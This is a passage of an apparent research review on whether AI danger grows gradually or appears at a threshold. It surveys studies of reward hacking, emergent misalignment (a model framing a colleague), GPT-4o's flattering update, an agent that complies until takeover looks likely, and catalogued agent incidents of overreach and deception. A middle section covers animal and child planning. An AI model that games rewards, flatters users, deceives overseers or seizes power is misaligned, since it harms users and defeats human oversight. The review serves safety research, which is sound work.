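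Strong optimisation can do harm when very large errors are more common than very good options. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove a result of this kind in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. But *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) describes a case in which the goal and the error are linked, and performance on the goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail. Developers would therefore need to know both how large the rare errors are and which answers they affect.

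### From bad answers to catastrophe

These experiments support the continuous view for the failures they cover. Harm grew gradually with optimisation, and results at low levels predicted results at higher ones. If every danger from AI followed such curves, developers could measure the early part and stop before the peak.

But optimisation pressure is different from agency (see the previous section). In best-of-n sampling, the language model stays the same whether it writes one answer or 60,000, and only the selection becomes stricter. Reinforcement learning does change the model, but these experiments rewarded it for single answers, not for carrying out plans. A smooth curve in d is therefore weak evidence of how risk changes as a system plans further ahead or understands its situation better.

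The gold standard is itself a flawed model. In the riddle, the gold model scored the pothole above the correct answer, the sponge. Raychev and colleagues found a more serious case, in which 94% of a model's stories began with the same line at the point where their gold model rated it highest. In seven of eight comparisons, their gold model also gave higher ratings to models trained by judges that did not reason first. A different judge compared 80 pairs of stories from two of these settings and chose the side the gold model had rated higher in only 42.

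If people and the gold model share a blind spot, the gold model's score can keep rising while real quality falls. Something similar happened at OpenAI in April 2025. Lambert's *Lecture 9*, from a course on training with human feedback, describes an update to GPT-4o that agreed with almost anything users said, including one user's claim to be both a god and a prophet. The reward had included users' thumbs-up ratings. The update did well on the company's standard tests and users in a trial preferred it, although expert testers said it "felt off". OpenAI withdrew it after three days. The failure was recoverable, but the company found it only after release because it had no test for this kind of flattery.

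The experiments also contain no agent that could resist correction. The worst thing these models could do was write a bad answer, and the researchers could always stop the run and return to an earlier version. The agent in the decision model, by contrast, complies until its chance of a successful takeover passes 60%. A curve fitted to tests of that agent would be smooth and accurate up to that point but would fail to predict the takeover attempt.

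Gao and colleagues similarly warn that their laws may break down once models can deliberately manipulate a proxy, which the models they tested were too weak to do. They add that such manipulation may bring abrupt changes, which other researchers have already seen in some reinforcement-learning agents.

A more relevant experiment would use agents that can tamper with their own scoring. Researchers could fit a curve to the behaviour of weaker agents, then check whether it predicts how often stronger ones tamper. Accurate predictions across a large increase in agency would support the continuous view much more strongly than the existing curves do. The threshold view would gain support if tampering rose suddenly with no sign of it in the weaker agents. *SimHack* (2026) attempts a related prediction, using a simulator fitted to earlier training runs to forecast when detectable reward hacking will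 begin.

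## Sudden changes of behaviour in trained models

Some flawed rewards produce a sudden drop in true reward instead of the smooth curves of the previous section. Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained reinforcement-learning agents on nine flawed rewards in four simulated environments. The largest networks had 100 to 10,000 times as many parameters as the smallest, depending on the environment. As the networks grew, the true reward fell in five of the nine cases, and in four of those five it fell abruptly. Pan and colleagues call these abrupt falls phase transitions because the agent switches to a different strategy at a certain size.

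In their main example, the agent controls a car that has to merge onto a busy highway. The designers want short commutes, but the proxy reward is the average speed of all the cars. Smaller networks merge and slow the other cars slightly. Larger networks stop the car on the ramp so that the highway traffic never slows down. With 20 cars on the highway and one on the ramp, if the car merges and all 21 then drive at 54 km/h, the average is 54. If it stays on the ramp and the others drive at 60, the average is about 57, even though the stopped car never finishes its commute. There is no useful strategy halfway between merging and stopping, so an agent that gets steadily better at raising the average still has to switch from one to the other.

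Three of the four abrupt falls came from traffic simulations, and the fourth from a simulated COVID epidemic in which the agent set social distancing rules and the proxy left out political backlash. Larger networks tightened the rules before hospitals filled up, which kept both intensive-care use and average restrictions low. Pan and colleagues treat this as a failure because people may resent restrictions when they see few signs of infection, but many public health officials would call it good policy.

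The one gradual fall is also debatable. In that experiment, an agent gave insulin to a simulated diabetic patient. Its proxy goal was to minimise health risk, while the true goal was to minimise cost. Larger networks made the patient safer but used more insulin. At the paper's prices of $1,350 for an emergency visit and $0.32 for a unit of insulin, preventing one visit loses money if it takes more than about 4,200 extra units.

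The abrupt falls would have been hard to predict. The proxy and the true reward usually rose and fell together, even in most cases where agents exploited the difference between them. Pan and colleagues also tried to detect bad agents by comparing their actions with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each detector they report scored below 60% on at least one task, where guessing would score 50%.

These agents had no strategic awareness, so behaviour can change abruptly without it. The results count against the assumption that harm always grows smoothly, but they don't show that danger begins with strategic reasoning.

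The highway agent's behaviour jumped between networks of different sizes. Behaviour can also jump while a single network is training, which is easier to deal with because developers can return to an earlier checkpoint, a saved copy of the model. Tests of a smaller model may give no sign of a failure that first appears in a larger one. A jump in a test score may also come from how the test is scored.

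### Hacking that takes over during training

*SimHack* records 325 training runs in which small language models practised programming problems and could cheat the automatic checks. It defines the onset of hacking as the first training step at which a model cheats in at least half of its attempts.

Reinforcement learning can make cheating rise steeply, because each rewarded cheat makes further cheating more likely. Suppose that a model cheats on one attempt in 1,000 at first, and that each training step raises the odds of cheating by 10%. The model will cheat on 1% of attempts after about 24 steps, 50% after about 72 and 90% after about 96. A developer who checked only at steps 20 and 90 would see the share of attempts with cheating go from under 1% to 84%, although the odds grew by the same 10% at every step.

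In this example, a model that cheats more at the start always reaches the onset sooner. In the real runs, some models that cheated more at the start took longer, and repeated runs with identical settings reached the onset at different times. Putting easy problems before hard ones also made hacking worse.

The onset was still fairly predictable. The researchers fitted a simulator to ten runs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model, then used it to predict the median onset for a 4-billion-parameter model under eight new combinations of settings. The predictions were off by 11%, compared with 24% for estimates based on five real runs of each combination. The researchers also used the simulator to reorder the same problems, which let them train for 97% longer before hacking took over.

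So a change can be steep and still predictable. But the simulator had learned from runs with the same loopholes, and the researchers could already detect the cheating. The simulator could not have predicted a kind of hack that had never appeared before.

### From hacking to wider misbehaviour

Reward hacking is more worrying if it changes how a model behaves elsewhere. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) that models which learned to hack coding tasks also misbehaved in unrelated tests. Outsiders can't inspect Anthropic's models or its training process, so Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with openly available equivalents. They report in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026) that they reproduced the hacking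 easily but had difficulty reproducing the wider misbehaviour.

Researchers trained four models on programming problems with three loopholes. In one version, the instructions described the loopholes and told the model not to use them. In another, the models first learned about the loopholes from about 70,000 invented articles, blog posts and research papers. All four models learned to exploit the loopholes in the first version under most settings, but only two did in the second. In one run of the first version, the model learned to exploit them and later stopped.

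The overall misalignment score is the average of six tests. The highest score in the second version was 12.8%, for a model with 7 billion parameters. One test, in which the model framed a colleague in 65% of trials, contributed 10.8 of those 12.8 points. In a second run with the same model and method, the model framed the colleague in 39% of trials.

Hacking may not explain all of this misbehaviour. A comparison model trained without the loopholes also became slightly more misaligned. Two other models became more misaligned from the invented documents, before they had practised any programming problems, though MacDiarmid and colleagues had seen no such effect. When Golechha and colleagues combined the two versions, the largest model became less misaligned.

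The replication also provides little evidence about timing. Golechha and colleagues tested every checkpoint of only one run. For the other runs, they chose a checkpoint from just after hacking peaked, so the results show how misaligned the models were by then but not whether the change was sudden.

Developers can reduce this kind of misalignment by mixing harmless examples into the training data or by training the model on good behaviour afterwards. They can also use inoculation prompting, which means asking for the bad behaviour during training so that the model doesn't learn to behave that way unasked. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested all three methods and found that each could hide the problem without fully removing it. The models behaved well in standard tests but misbehaved when a prompt resembled the original training data or the inoculation prompt. A tester who switched from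 ordinary prompts to one of these would see a sudden change in behaviour, even though the model had not changed.

### A jump that survived and a cure that did not

Narrow training can cause broad misbehaviour even without reward hacking, which researchers call emergent misalignment. In 2025, Betley and colleagues showed that a model trained to write insecure code could give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Turner and colleagues then reported a sharp transition during such training, in both the model's behaviour and the parameters they were adjusting.

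In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) tested how robust these changes are. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At regular intervals they asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each, and another model judged the answers. The share of misaligned answers jumped soon after the first risky training began. Training on 40 examples of safe advice brought it back down, and the second round of risky advice then had little effect.

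The model's apparently quick and lasting recovery after a small amount of good training largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues controlled for the length of the answers, though the original jump still occurred. The safe answers had been much longer than the risky ones. When the lengths were similar, the second round of risky advice made the model misaligned again.

They also failed to confirm that a sudden internal change accompanies the change in behaviour. Training began moving the parameters in a sharply different direction at about step 200, but this shift did not match the rise in misaligned answers. The direction also kept swinging throughout training, more strongly in later phases.

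Frequent testing can reveal a more gradual process. *Emergent Misalignment* tested a 7-billion-parameter model at every checkpoint and found that different kinds of misbehaviour appeared at different times. When trained on flawed medical data, the model began to invent facts 18 to 22 checkpoints before it gave malicious answers. When trained on flawed maths data, it also invented more facts but never became malicious.

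### Sudden scores from steady changes

Some jumps in measured misalignment may come from the scoring. The judge in Rao and colleagues' experiment rated each answer's alignment from 0 to 100, and coherent answers counted as misaligned only if they scored below 30. Suppose a model's average rating falls by 10 points per checkpoint, from 60 to 10, and individual ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The share of answers below 30 is then 0.1%, 2%, 16%, 50%, 84% and 98%. Most of the rise happens within three checkpoints, even though the average rating falls at a constant rate.

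According to *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), the rate also depends on the judge and the questions, and a drop in competence can look like misalignment. The paper instead measures eight behaviours separately and compares each with the same behaviour in the original model. A single rate measured overall misalignment reasonably well, but it could be low even when one behaviour had changed a lot. Similarly, the model that framed a colleague in 65% of trials had an average score of only 12.8%.

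*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) makes the best-known argument that scoring creates jumps in measured ability. Other researchers had reported "emergent abilities", which seemed to be absent in small models and to appear suddenly in larger ones. The paper found that over 92% of the claimed cases in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under one of two scoring rules that give no credit for a nearly correct answer.

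For example, three models that add numbers with five-digit answers might get each digit right 50%, 70% and 90% of the time. They would get 2.5, 1.5 and 0.5 digits wrong on average, which is a steady improvement, but their chances of getting all five digits right would be 3%, 17% and 59%. When Schaeffer and colleagues rescored GPT-3 models' arithmetic by counting wrong digits, the improvement looked gradual instead of sudden.

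Small tests make the effect stronger. A model that answers 0.3% of questions correctly has a 74% chance of getting none right on a 100-question test, and so appearing to lack the ability. When Schaeffer and colleagues used more questions, even the smallest GPT-3 model did better than chance.

Some jumps remain when performance is scored differently. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) rescored two knowledge tests using the probability that a model assigned to the correct answer. Performance still improved sharply only after the model's error in predicting its training text fell below a certain level. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) found that several continuous measures, including word length, jumped at the same time, which is hard to explain by one badly chosen score.

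The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) also questions how Schaeffer and colleagues defined a jump. Their formula divides the range of a set of scores by the typical step between them. If four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%, the result is 8.5, which is too low to count as emergence, although the last step is plainly a jump.

Even when a jump comes from the scoring, the all-or-nothing score may be the one that matters for safety. A cyberattack that fails at its last step may do no harm, so the danger can rise steeply, like the success rate of the 20-step plan described earlier. If Schaeffer and colleagues are right, developers may be able to predict even this steep rise by measuring the steps separately.

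Chance can also produce a jump. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained many models at each of several sizes to add numbers, varying only the random elements of training. At many sizes the models split into two groups, one that could add numbers longer than those in training and one that did poorly. Performance on the task appeared to improve smoothly or suddenly with size, depending on which random settings the researchers picked.

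Suppose the chance of landing in the successful group is 20% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 80% for a large one. A company that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing a single jump from failure to success, even though the chance of success rose steadily with size. It would need several runs at each size to distinguish a real jump from a steady rise, which is very expensive for the largest models.

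### Random errors and consistent goals

A sudden change is more dangerous if the new behaviour serves a consistent goal. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, studied whether AI models' errors have this consistency. They gave models the same question at least 30 times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers scatter around their average. A clock that is always ten minutes fast has only bias. A clock that is ten minutes fast half the time and ten minutes slow the other half has only variance, though it is just as wrong. Hägele and colleagues define "error-incoherence" as the share of the error that comes from variance, which is 0 for the first clock and 1 for the second.

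Researchers tested models on science and general-knowledge questions, software repairs and questions about AI safety. In every setting, the share of variance rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually need more reasoning, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were still less consistent, although they were about as accurate.

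The effect of model size was mixed. In the Qwen3 family, with models of up to 32 billion parameters, larger models made fewer errors overall. The share of their error due to variance fell on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest was noisy. In a separate experiment, models learned to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models reduced bias faster than variance, which suggests that they learned the right target before they learned to pursue it consistently.

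Developers can reduce random errors by averaging several answers, but this doesn't help with consistent errors. If a model's squared bias is 1 and its variance is 9, averaging nine answers cuts the variance to 1 and leaves the bias unchanged. An agent acting in the world often can't average over several attempts, because it can't undo its first action and try again.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that future AI failures are more likely to resemble industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. That would favour the view that risk grows smoothly with agency. Copies of a model that each fail in a different way would have difficulty carrying out a takeover that requires many steps, and people would probably see many smaller accidents first.

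Critics question whether the experiments support this conclusion. In *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, the forum writer RobertM points out that error-incoherence measures what share of the error comes from variance, not how large the error is. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would be highly "incoherent" but would almost never fail. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's co-authors, replied that such a model would still be less worrying, because any wrong goal it pursued would vary between copies and over time. Sohl-Dickstein also described the effect of model size as complex but the link with task length as extremely robust.

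That link may have a simpler explanation. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that a long chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers seem plausible than a short one can. The questions would then make longer attempts less consistent, whichever model was answering.

RobertM and Sohl-Dickstein also disagree about an AI that hides its goals. Sohl-Dickstein argues that its failures would count as bias, because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody intended. RobertM replied to another commenter that such an AI would look friendly while people were measuring it. The agent in the earlier decision model shows how both could be right. Until its chance of a successful takeover passes 60%, it tries to answer correctly, so its only errors are honest mistakes, which may be mostly random. The share of its error that comes from variance could therefore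 stay high until just before the takeover attempt.

The experiments also leave out flawed rewards, because Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear right answers. They worry that when the training objective is wrong, the resulting bias will become the main source of error as models grow more capable and their other errors shrink. The agent that keeps its car off the highway has this kind of bias, and more training on average speed would reinforce it.

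## Planning and foresight in animals and children

The threshold view requires a kind of strategic reasoning that a system either has or lacks. Researchers can look for such a dividing line in animals and young children, because many of them plan a little but none plan as well as an adult human. If planning appears all at once, some species and ages should have it and others should lack it, whereas if it grows out of many smaller skills, some animals should plan well in some ways and badly in others. Psychologists have studied this question for decades, but they often disagree about what a result shows because they can observe only behaviour.

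### Goals and habits

A rat may press a lever because it wants the food that follows. It may also press out of habit, because pressing has produced food before, like the program described earlier that repeats its winning moves at Pong. The two kinds of rat behave the same way until the food loses its appeal.

In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation*, Adams and Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one food, and also gave them a second food that did not depend on pressing. Away from the lever, they put the rats off one of the foods by making them ill after they ate it. They then let the rats press again, but gave them no food. The rats pressed less if they had been put off the food that pressing used to produce. They had never pressed the lever and received food they disliked, so they must have combined two separate facts, that pressing produces this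 food and that this food is now bad.

Klossek, Russell and Dickinson used the same method in 2008 with children aged one to four. The children touched pictures on a screen to see clips from different cartoons, and the researchers then showed them one cartoon until they tired of it. Children older than about two then touched that cartoon's picture less often, but the youngest did not.

Goal-directed action of this simple kind is common. Rats are capable of it, and children seem to be by their third year. Whether an action is goal-directed depends on the situation as well as the animal. Long practice can turn a goal-directed action into a habit, so a rat that passes the test early in its training may fail it later.

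The rats nearly meet the definition of consequentialist reasoning given earlier, since they choose an action by its expected result and how much they want that result. Yet nobody considers their planning dangerous. If danger begins at a threshold of reasoning, that threshold must be well above the point at which an agent first acts for the sake of an outcome.

### Acting now for a later need

A harder test is whether an animal will prepare for a need it will have only later. Mulcahy and Call (2006), in *Apes save tools for future use*, tested this in bonobos and orangutans. As Scientific American reports, they first trained five apes of each species to use a tool to get a treat out of an apparatus. They then blocked access to the treat, let each ape choose among suitable and unsuitable tools, sent it to a waiting room and removed the tools it had left behind. An hour later, the ape could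 return and get the treat if it had brought a suitable tool. The apes did this more often than the baseline rate. They also did so after 14 hours, and when they could not see the apparatus while choosing.

To test whether carrying the tool had become rewarding in itself, the researchers offered four apes a treat for bringing it back but didn't let them use it on the apparatus. Two of the four never brought it and the other two seldom did, according to Science News' *Mental Leap*.

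In *Planning for the future by western scrub-jays*, Raby, Alexis, Dickinson and colleagues (2007) studied birds that hide food and come back for it. The jays learned that they would get breakfast after a night in one compartment but not after a night in another. When the researchers unexpectedly gave them food to store one evening, the jays put more of it in the compartment without breakfast. In a second experiment, each compartment served a different food, and the jays stored each food in the compartment that would lack it. *New research shakes belief that forethought is unique to humans* (2007) presents this as the first example of future planning in a non-human animal, although the apes had saved their tools a year earlier.

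Ravens store food too, so in 2017 Can Kabadayi and Mathias Osvath tested them on two things they don't do in the wild, using tools and bartering. Five hand-raised ravens learned to put a stone into an apparatus, or give a bottle cap to a person, in return for a good treat. Each bird then chose between the useful object and three useless ones, so a random guess would be right 25% of the time. It could use its choice only after 15 minutes, or after 17 hours in another experiment. By the 17-hour test, the ravens chose correctly on almost every trial. They also preferred the useful object to a small treat they could have eaten at once.

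Not everyone accepts that these animals were planning. National Geographic's *Bird-brained jays can plan for the future* concluded that jays can travel mentally in time, as humans do. Thomas Suddendorf and Michael Corballis argued the same year that this kind of foresight means imagining a particular future event, and that no experiment had convincingly shown it in an animal. A bird that habitually stores food may have an inborn routine for spreading it around, and an ape with weeks of practice may pick up a tool because it associates the tool with treats.

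Some of the sceptics' evidence has weakened. Suddendorf and Corballis had cited an experiment in which apes failed to keep an object and exchange it for food later, as evidence of "surprisingly poor" foresight. *Great apes can defer exchange* repeated the experiment and found that chimpanzees and orangutans could make the exchange, but conceded that heavy training might have made the object attractive for its own sake. Other experiments found that jays and their relatives store the food they will want later, even when they want something different now. *Do Asian elephants plan for mutually-exclusive outcomes?* (Hope, Dittakul and colleagues, 2025) cites these experiments as evidence that animals prepare for the future, but notes that researchers still dispute whether any animal deliberately plans for it.

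### A learner that never looks ahead

Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, made the sceptical case precise by simulating the ape and raven experiments with a learner that remembers what has led to reward but does not imagine the future.

The learner stores two kinds of number. The first, v, is the learned value of an action in a given situation, such as picking up the stone. The second, w, is the learned value of a situation itself, such as standing at the apparatus. After each step, both numbers move part of the way towards the value of whatever came next:

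Δv = α(u′ + w′ − v)

Δw = α(u′ + w′ − w)

Here α is the learning rate, u′ is the inborn value of the next situation, and w′ is its learned value. The good treat has an inborn value of 6, and the apparatus has none. When the simulated raven first uses the stone to get the treat, the apparatus gains some learned value. The next time, picking up the stone leads to an apparatus that now has value, so picking up the stone gains value too. Trainers use the same process when they teach a rabbit to work for the sound of a clicker that it has often heard before food.

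The higher the v of taking an object, the more likely the learner is to choose it. Suppose that each action starts with a value of 1, as in Lind's simulations, that α is 0.2, and that the three useless objects keep their starting value. The simulated raven's chance of choosing the stone is then 25% before training, 28% after three training trials, 45% after five, 85% after ten and 95% after fifteen. Most of the increase comes between the third trial and the tenth, even though the learning rule never changes.

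This learner's memories last, so a delay of 17 hours makes little difference to it. It also prefers the stone to a small treat once the stone has become more valuable, so it appears to have self-control. When Lind removed w from the model, the learner could no longer do either task, because picking up a stone never brings food immediately.

With 500 simulated animals per experiment, the full model reproduced the main patterns in the real data. The simulated ravens did better than the simulated apes, as in the real experiments, because the ravens had more training and had also learned that the other objects were useless. The simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones, and the model matched the apes worst in the test where they did not need the tool. Lind concludes only that associative learning could explain the results, which is the most that a good fit can show.

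Lind's model cannot reproduce what the rats did in the lever experiment. In its equations, the value of pressing changes only after the animal presses and experiences what follows. Making the food repulsive somewhere else would leave that value unchanged, and a simulated rat would keep pressing. Animals therefore have at least one ability that the model lacks, but the choice of a tool doesn't show whether the apes or ravens were using that ability. Researchers could find out by spoiling the treat after training and then checking whether the animals still took the tool.

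### Two possible futures

In all these experiments the apparatus stayed where it had always been, so the future resembled the past. Real plans must often allow for more than one outcome. In 2016 Jonathan Redshaw and Suddendorf devised a simple test of this ability. An experimenter drops a ball into a tube shaped like an upside-down Y. The ball can come out of either exit, so the only sure way to catch it is to put a hand under each.

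*Young children's capacity to imagine and prepare for certain and uncertain future outcomes* (Redshaw, Leamy and colleagues, 2018) summarises the results for children aged two to four, who had 12 tries each. Most four-year-olds covered both exits from the first try onwards. All the two-year-olds and many of the three-year-olds covered only one exit on the first try, and many of those who later covered both went back to covering one. Great apes did about as well as the two-year-olds. *Young Children From Three Diverse Cultures Spontaneously and Consistently Prepare for Alternative Future Possibilities* (Redshaw, Suddendorf and colleagues, 2019) reports a later study of 193 children aged three to six from a Western city and two isolated communities. Some three-year-olds in each culture could prepare for both outcomes, and most of the oldest children did.

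Young children might fail the forked-tube task because they can't manage both hands at once. To check this, the 2018 study also had 32 children aged about two and a half try to catch two balls dropped at the same time down two separate tubes, which takes the same movement but involves no uncertainty. Of the 16 children who began with the forked tube, ten never covered both of its exits and two always did. With the separate tubes, 12 of the same 16 covered both exits every time.

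The other 16 children began with the separate tubes, and all of them later covered both exits of the forked tube at least once. But nine then went back to using one hand. Those nine had learned a useful movement, apparently without understanding why it worked.

Redshaw and Suddendorf suspect that the missing ability is to recognise that one's own prediction could be wrong, which would be a good candidate for a real step in reasoning. At about the age of four, children also begin to understand that another person can believe something false. This seems to require a similar ability, so one new skill might explain success in several tests. If so, the same children should pass both kinds of test, but Redshaw and Suddendorf (2024) acknowledge in *Can chimpanzees conceive of mutually exclusive future possibilities?* that researchers have yet to show that success in one test of this kind is linked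 to success in others. Some four-year-olds may also pass the tube test by matching one hand to each hole, without thinking about the future.

*Future thinking* (Seed and Dickerson, 2016) offers a simpler explanation. Young children and chimpanzees both have trouble with tubes in general, and expect food dropped into a slanted tube to fall straight down. They may therefore lack some knowledge about tubes rather than the concept of an uncertain future. In an earlier experiment, a toy mouse could come down either side of a forked slide, and children aged three to five had to lay out mats to protect it. Only a minority put a mat on both sides, but the children could say where the mouse would have landed if it had gone the other way, so they could think about the alternative before they could act on it without help.

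### Chimpanzees that cover both exits

The apparent gap between four-year-olds and apes has narrowed since 2016. In *Chimpanzees prepare for alternative possible outcomes*, Engelmann, Völter and colleagues (2023) doubted that covering tubes with the palms comes naturally to chimpanzees and gave 15 of them a different task. Each animal had two pieces of food on two tilting platforms, and a human competitor dropped a stone through a tube to tip one of the platforms. A chimpanzee could save its food by holding a platform steady. The stone could hit only one platform if the tube was straight, but either one if it was forked. The chimpanzees held both platforms on 73% of trials with the forked tube and 49% with the straight one.

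Redshaw and Suddendorf object that holding both platforms cannot require much insight if chimpanzees do it half the time when they have no reason to. On the first trial, eight animals held both platforms under the forked tube and seven did under the straight one. Redshaw and Suddendorf also point out that the chimpanzee wanted both pieces of food, so it could succeed by thinking "I want this one and that one", and a second exit above the second piece may have drawn its attention there. That way of thinking does not help in the original test, which has only one ball.

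Holding a second platform takes a chimpanzee almost no effort, so doing it when there is no need is weak evidence of confusion. The explanation based on attention is harder to dismiss because it would produce the same difference between the two conditions.

Redshaw and Suddendorf also doubt that awkward movements explain the earlier failures. In their studies of 14 apes and monkeys, five animals covered both exits without any training, then went back to covering one. Lambert and Osvath (2018), in *Comparing chimpanzees' preparatory responses to known and unknown future outcomes*, had questioned whether the tube test is reliable for chimpanzees. But in their data, chimpanzees covered both tubes on 24.4% of trials when two rewards were certain to fall, and on only 3.4% when one reward could fall from either tube. So the chimpanzees found the movement hard even when the outcome was certain,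 and uncertainty added to the difficulty.

*Chimpanzees spontaneously prepare for mutually exclusive possibilities* (Warren, Pilgrim and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest result, from a test much like the original. Each of 21 chimpanzees had 18 tries with a U-shaped tube. While alone, eleven covered both ends at least once, four did so on at least half of their tries, and one did so on all 18. On average, the chimpanzees covered both ends on 21% of tries. This rose to 34% when they returned to the task alone after sessions in pairs, and eight then covered both ends at least half the time. They live in the same Ugandan sanctuary as the chimpanzees in the platform experiment, so some may have had practice at similar tasks.

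Elephants also vary. Hope and colleagues tested 12 of them on a forked tube whose two openings an elephant can cover by curling its trunk under both. Eight did this at least once, but only one, Nammei, did it with any regularity. She first managed it after 205 tries, then covered both openings in 46% of the remaining tries she made alone. Her late and inconsistent success suggests that she learned a trick that worked, rather than suddenly understanding that the food could fall from either opening.

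A researcher who drew a line between humans and apes in 2016 would now have to move or blur it, though the apes have not changed. More of them have since taken the test, under conditions that suited them better, and some passed.

### Tiers of agency or many separate skills

The psychologist Michael Tomasello gives the best-known account of agency as a series of steps, in *The Evolution of Agency* (2022). He describes four tiers:

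- Goal-directed agents, such as lizards, pursue a goal, notice what is relevant to it and decide whether to act.
- Intentional agents, such as squirrels, can also consider alternative actions before choosing one, and can stop themselves from acting on impulse.
- Rational agents, such as great apes, understand something of why events happen and why others act, and can reflect on their own decisions.
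- Socially normative agents, which are humans, form goals together and hold one another to shared rules.

Each tier adds a level of control to the old ones. A squirrel pursues food as a lizard does, but it can also monitor and adjust how it does so. If Tomasello is right, agency changes in kind more than once. That would give the threshold view a precedent in nature, although its proponents would still need to identify which change makes an agent dangerous.

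Some evidence fits the tier for great apes. Tomasello's *Social cognition and metacognition in great apes* describes an experiment in which a person who had been feeding a chimpanzee stood up and turned towards a second bucket of food. Chimpanzees usually hurried ahead to that bucket. But if a walkie-talkie had just sounded from the same direction, they stayed where they were for longer, presumably because they took the same movement to mean that the person was going to answer the walkie-talkie, not fetch food.

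Other evidence fits the tiers less well, because animals do not perform at the same level across tasks. Apes can save a tool overnight, a kind of task children pass at three or four. On the forked tube, which requires planning only seconds ahead, most apes behave like two-year-olds. This unevenness makes more sense if planning involves separate skills, such as remembering a tool, allowing for two outcomes and reading another's intentions, that can develop at different rates.

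Planning may also take several forms. Voelter and Call (2014) distinguish between working out a whole sequence of steps in advance and looking ahead only to choose the current move. An animal may use both, and the simpler method is not just a weaker form of the other, since it can be more efficient when the animal knows little about the problem.

When researchers measure the skills that support planning, they usually find a range of scores. One task in *The structure of executive functions in preschool children and chimpanzees* tests working memory, the ability to keep track of information while using it, by having children search for rewards in boxes. Children averaged 0.88 out of 1 on the easier version and 0.74 on the harder one. Individual scores on the harder version ranged from 0.33 to 1, so the children showed different degrees of working memory rather than simply having or lacking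 it. The chimpanzees, tested on an adapted version, did no better than chance even in the easier condition.

Tomasello's tiers are partly compatible with graded skills. A tier describes how an animal's control of its behaviour is organised, and that organisation could take millions of years to develop. *Agency as an Inherent Property of Living Organisms* suggests that the ability to decide between imagined alternatives probably developed slowly during human evolution, and notes that it is often hard to tell whether an animal has it. So even if the tiers are real, the change from one to the next may have been gradual.

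### From children and apes to AI systems

As in the earlier decision model, behaviour can change suddenly while its causes change gradually. Over a year, a girl may suspect more and more strongly that the ball could come out on the other side, but the tube test can't detect this until she reaches out her second hand. A test that records only whether an AI agent resisted an instruction would have the same limitation. Asking the agent what it expects to happen might reveal a gradual change.

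A smooth average can also hide sudden changes in individuals, as in the earlier sampling example. Seed and Dickerson report that children's success in the original tube study rose linearly with age, but the line could look the same if each child switched suddenly from using one hand to using two, some at two and a half and others as late as four and a half. Comparing children of different ages cannot distinguish gradual from sudden change, so researchers would need to test the same children repeatedly.

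The available individual records show few abrupt, lasting improvements. Over half of the two-and-a-half-year-olds who had first practised with separate tubes went back to one hand after using two, and most of the chimpanzees that ever covered both ends did so on fewer than half of their tries. This supports the view that planning develops continuously, at least for simple plans to get food. It is much weaker evidence about how harm grows, because none of these experiments gave an animal a chance to gain power over people or to avoid correction.

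The samples are also small. The main chimpanzee results come from groups of 15 and 21 animals in one sanctuary, so a few unusually able individuals can change the findings. Children, apes and ravens vary in when they first pass a test, so researchers who see an early success have warning that more will follow. Copies of one AI model lack this natural variation, so researchers may get no such warning.

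AI systems also learn in a different order from children. A child acts on objects for years before she can describe a plan. A language model first learns from a vast amount of human writing, including plans of every length and accounts of how people have gained power, and only then learns to carry out tasks. It may therefore have some skills of an adult planner but lack others that a four-year-old has. Children in very different societies start preparing for two possible outcomes at about the same age, so parents know roughly what to expect next. Developers don't have a similar guide for their models, because they change the size, data and training from one generation to the next.

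## Incidents involving AI agents

Developers can't be sure what their next model will do, but they have records of what earlier models did. If danger grows smoothly with agency, those records should contain mild failures first and worse failures of the same kind later. If danger begins at a threshold, the records may contain only mild failures, or a sudden failure of a new kind. Researchers have compiled two large collections of incidents, and OpenAI and Anthropic have each investigated serious cases of their own from 2026.

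### What the collections count

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* listed 44 cases in June 2026. METR grades each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection). Each scale has four tiers, based on how much oversight it would have taken to catch or stop the agent. In the top tier, the agent resists people investigating it or trying to shut it down. Twenty-five cases involved both overreach and deception, and in five the agent took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent effectively disabled a monitor or erased evidence from its logs.

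That last finding is only partly reassuring, because an agent that had erased the evidence would probably not appear in the catalogue. Even a random sample of 44 with no such case would be consistent with a true share of up to about 7%.

The sample is also far from random. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 successful cheats. Another 21 came from Anthropic's system cards, which report how the company tested each model, and only three came from OpenAI. This difference may reflect how much each company publishes rather than how its models behave. METR also warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

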